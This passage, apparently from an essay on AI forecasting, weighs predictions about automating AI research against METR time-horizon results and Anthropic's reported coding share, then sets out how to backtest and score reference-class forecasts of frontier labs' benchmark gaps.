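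Redwood Research argued mostly from an outside view. If METR's trend continued, models would complete 16-hour tasks half the time by the end of 2026, which is far from automating a research laboratory. An advance large enough to break the trend seemed to happen roughly once a decade. At that rate, the chance of one in the sixteen months to March 2027 is about 12%, and not every such advance would be enough to automate a laboratory.

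In December 2026 the forecast is still open. In August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research under human supervision, far short of virtually all of it. Still, progress has been faster than the sceptical case assumed. In March 2026, METR's tests put Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, nine months early. Redwood Research expected AI to make research engineers perhaps twice as fast by early 2027, while Cotra estimated a speedup of four to nine times for researchers at Anthropic. The forecast will probably fail on the strict test, but by a smaller margin than extending the 2025 trend suggested.

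Even a clear result will be weak evidence of who forecasts better in general. Suppose someone trusts the 50% and 6% forecasts equally beforehand. If powerful AI doesn't arrive, the probability that the 6% forecast was better rises only to 65% (0.94/(0.94 + 0.5)). If it does arrive, the probability that the 50% forecast was better rises to 89%.

More forecasts could be scored if they covered shorter periods. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code by some time between June and September 2025. Redwood Research judged that this had not happened, though it called the situation complicated. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, so the prediction was probably many months early even for Anthropic's own code.

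### Designing a fair test

A forecaster can test a reference-class method on past data without waiting for 2027. A fair test would go like this:

1. Write down the class, the formula, the measure and the dates before looking at any results.
2. For each starting date, use only what was known then, including the edition of the index that was current. List the labs as they stood on that date, including any that later gave up.
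3. Choose one lab and one later period, and hide that lab's result along with every other lab's result from the same period.
4. Calculate the range, reveal the result, and record whether it fell inside and how wide the range was.
5. Repeat this for every lab and period, and compare the share of hits with the stated probability.

The third step is easy to get wrong. Suppose a forecaster hides each of eight labs in turn and predicts that its gap will fall within the range of the other seven labs' gaps on the same date. Without ties, the largest and smallest gaps will always fall outside that range and the other six will always fall inside it. The predictions will be right exactly 75% of the time whatever the data, so the test can't show that the method is inaccurate.

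The earlier table of gaps below the trend line is enough to run a rough version of the proper test. For each lab, the forecaster uses the other seven labs' gaps on one date to predict that lab's gap on the next date.

| Period | Inside the range of the other seven (75% expected) | Inside the 90% normal range |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 to March 2026 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| March to August 2026 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

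Overall, 81% of outcomes fell within the 75% ranges and 94% within the 90% ranges, close to the stated rates. All the misses were for Meta and OpenAI. In the first period, Meta fell further behind than any rival had been, and its result was outside both ranges. On two occasions, OpenAI was closer to the line than any rival had been.

This test is too lenient because the gaps come from a later edition of the index and leave out errors in the trend. The ranges were also very wide. OpenAI's 90% range for August 2026 ran from 5 points above the line to 25 below it, about two years of progress.

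Counting only hits favors wide ranges, so a fair test should also penalize width. A common rule scores a 90% range by adding its width to 20 points for every point by which the result falls outside it, and lower scores are better. If the result for December 2027 were 178, OpenAI's range of 170 to 181 would score 11, and the wider range of 165 to 186 would score 21. If the result were 184, the narrow range would score 11 + 20 × 3, or 71, and the wide range would still score 21.

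### Why one good year proves little

Hits in the same period are not independent. In the earlier example, where a common surprise moves every lab's score, a forecaster who ignored that surprise gave a range of ±4.9 points instead of ±8.2.

That range will contain about seven of eight labs in a year when the common surprise is zero, and its width will seem right. It will contain only about one of the eight in a year when every lab gains eight points more than expected. Because the count depends mainly on the common surprise that year, eight labs in one year provide only one observation for judging how large common surprises can be.

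Eight labs' results from one year provide somewhat more evidence about the range as a whole, because the labs' own variation also affects whether results fall inside it. If the forecaster uses the correct range of ±8.2, these eight results are equivalent to about three independent results for measuring its coverage. Measuring 90% coverage with a standard error of five percentage points takes 36 independent results, or about thirteen years of data on eight labs.

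The same problem limits what the 2025 survey can show. Its medians were fairly accurate in a year when the frontier stayed on the faster trend that began in September 2024. A survey taken just before that change would have been a harder test, because extending the old trend would have given far too low a forecast for any leading lab.
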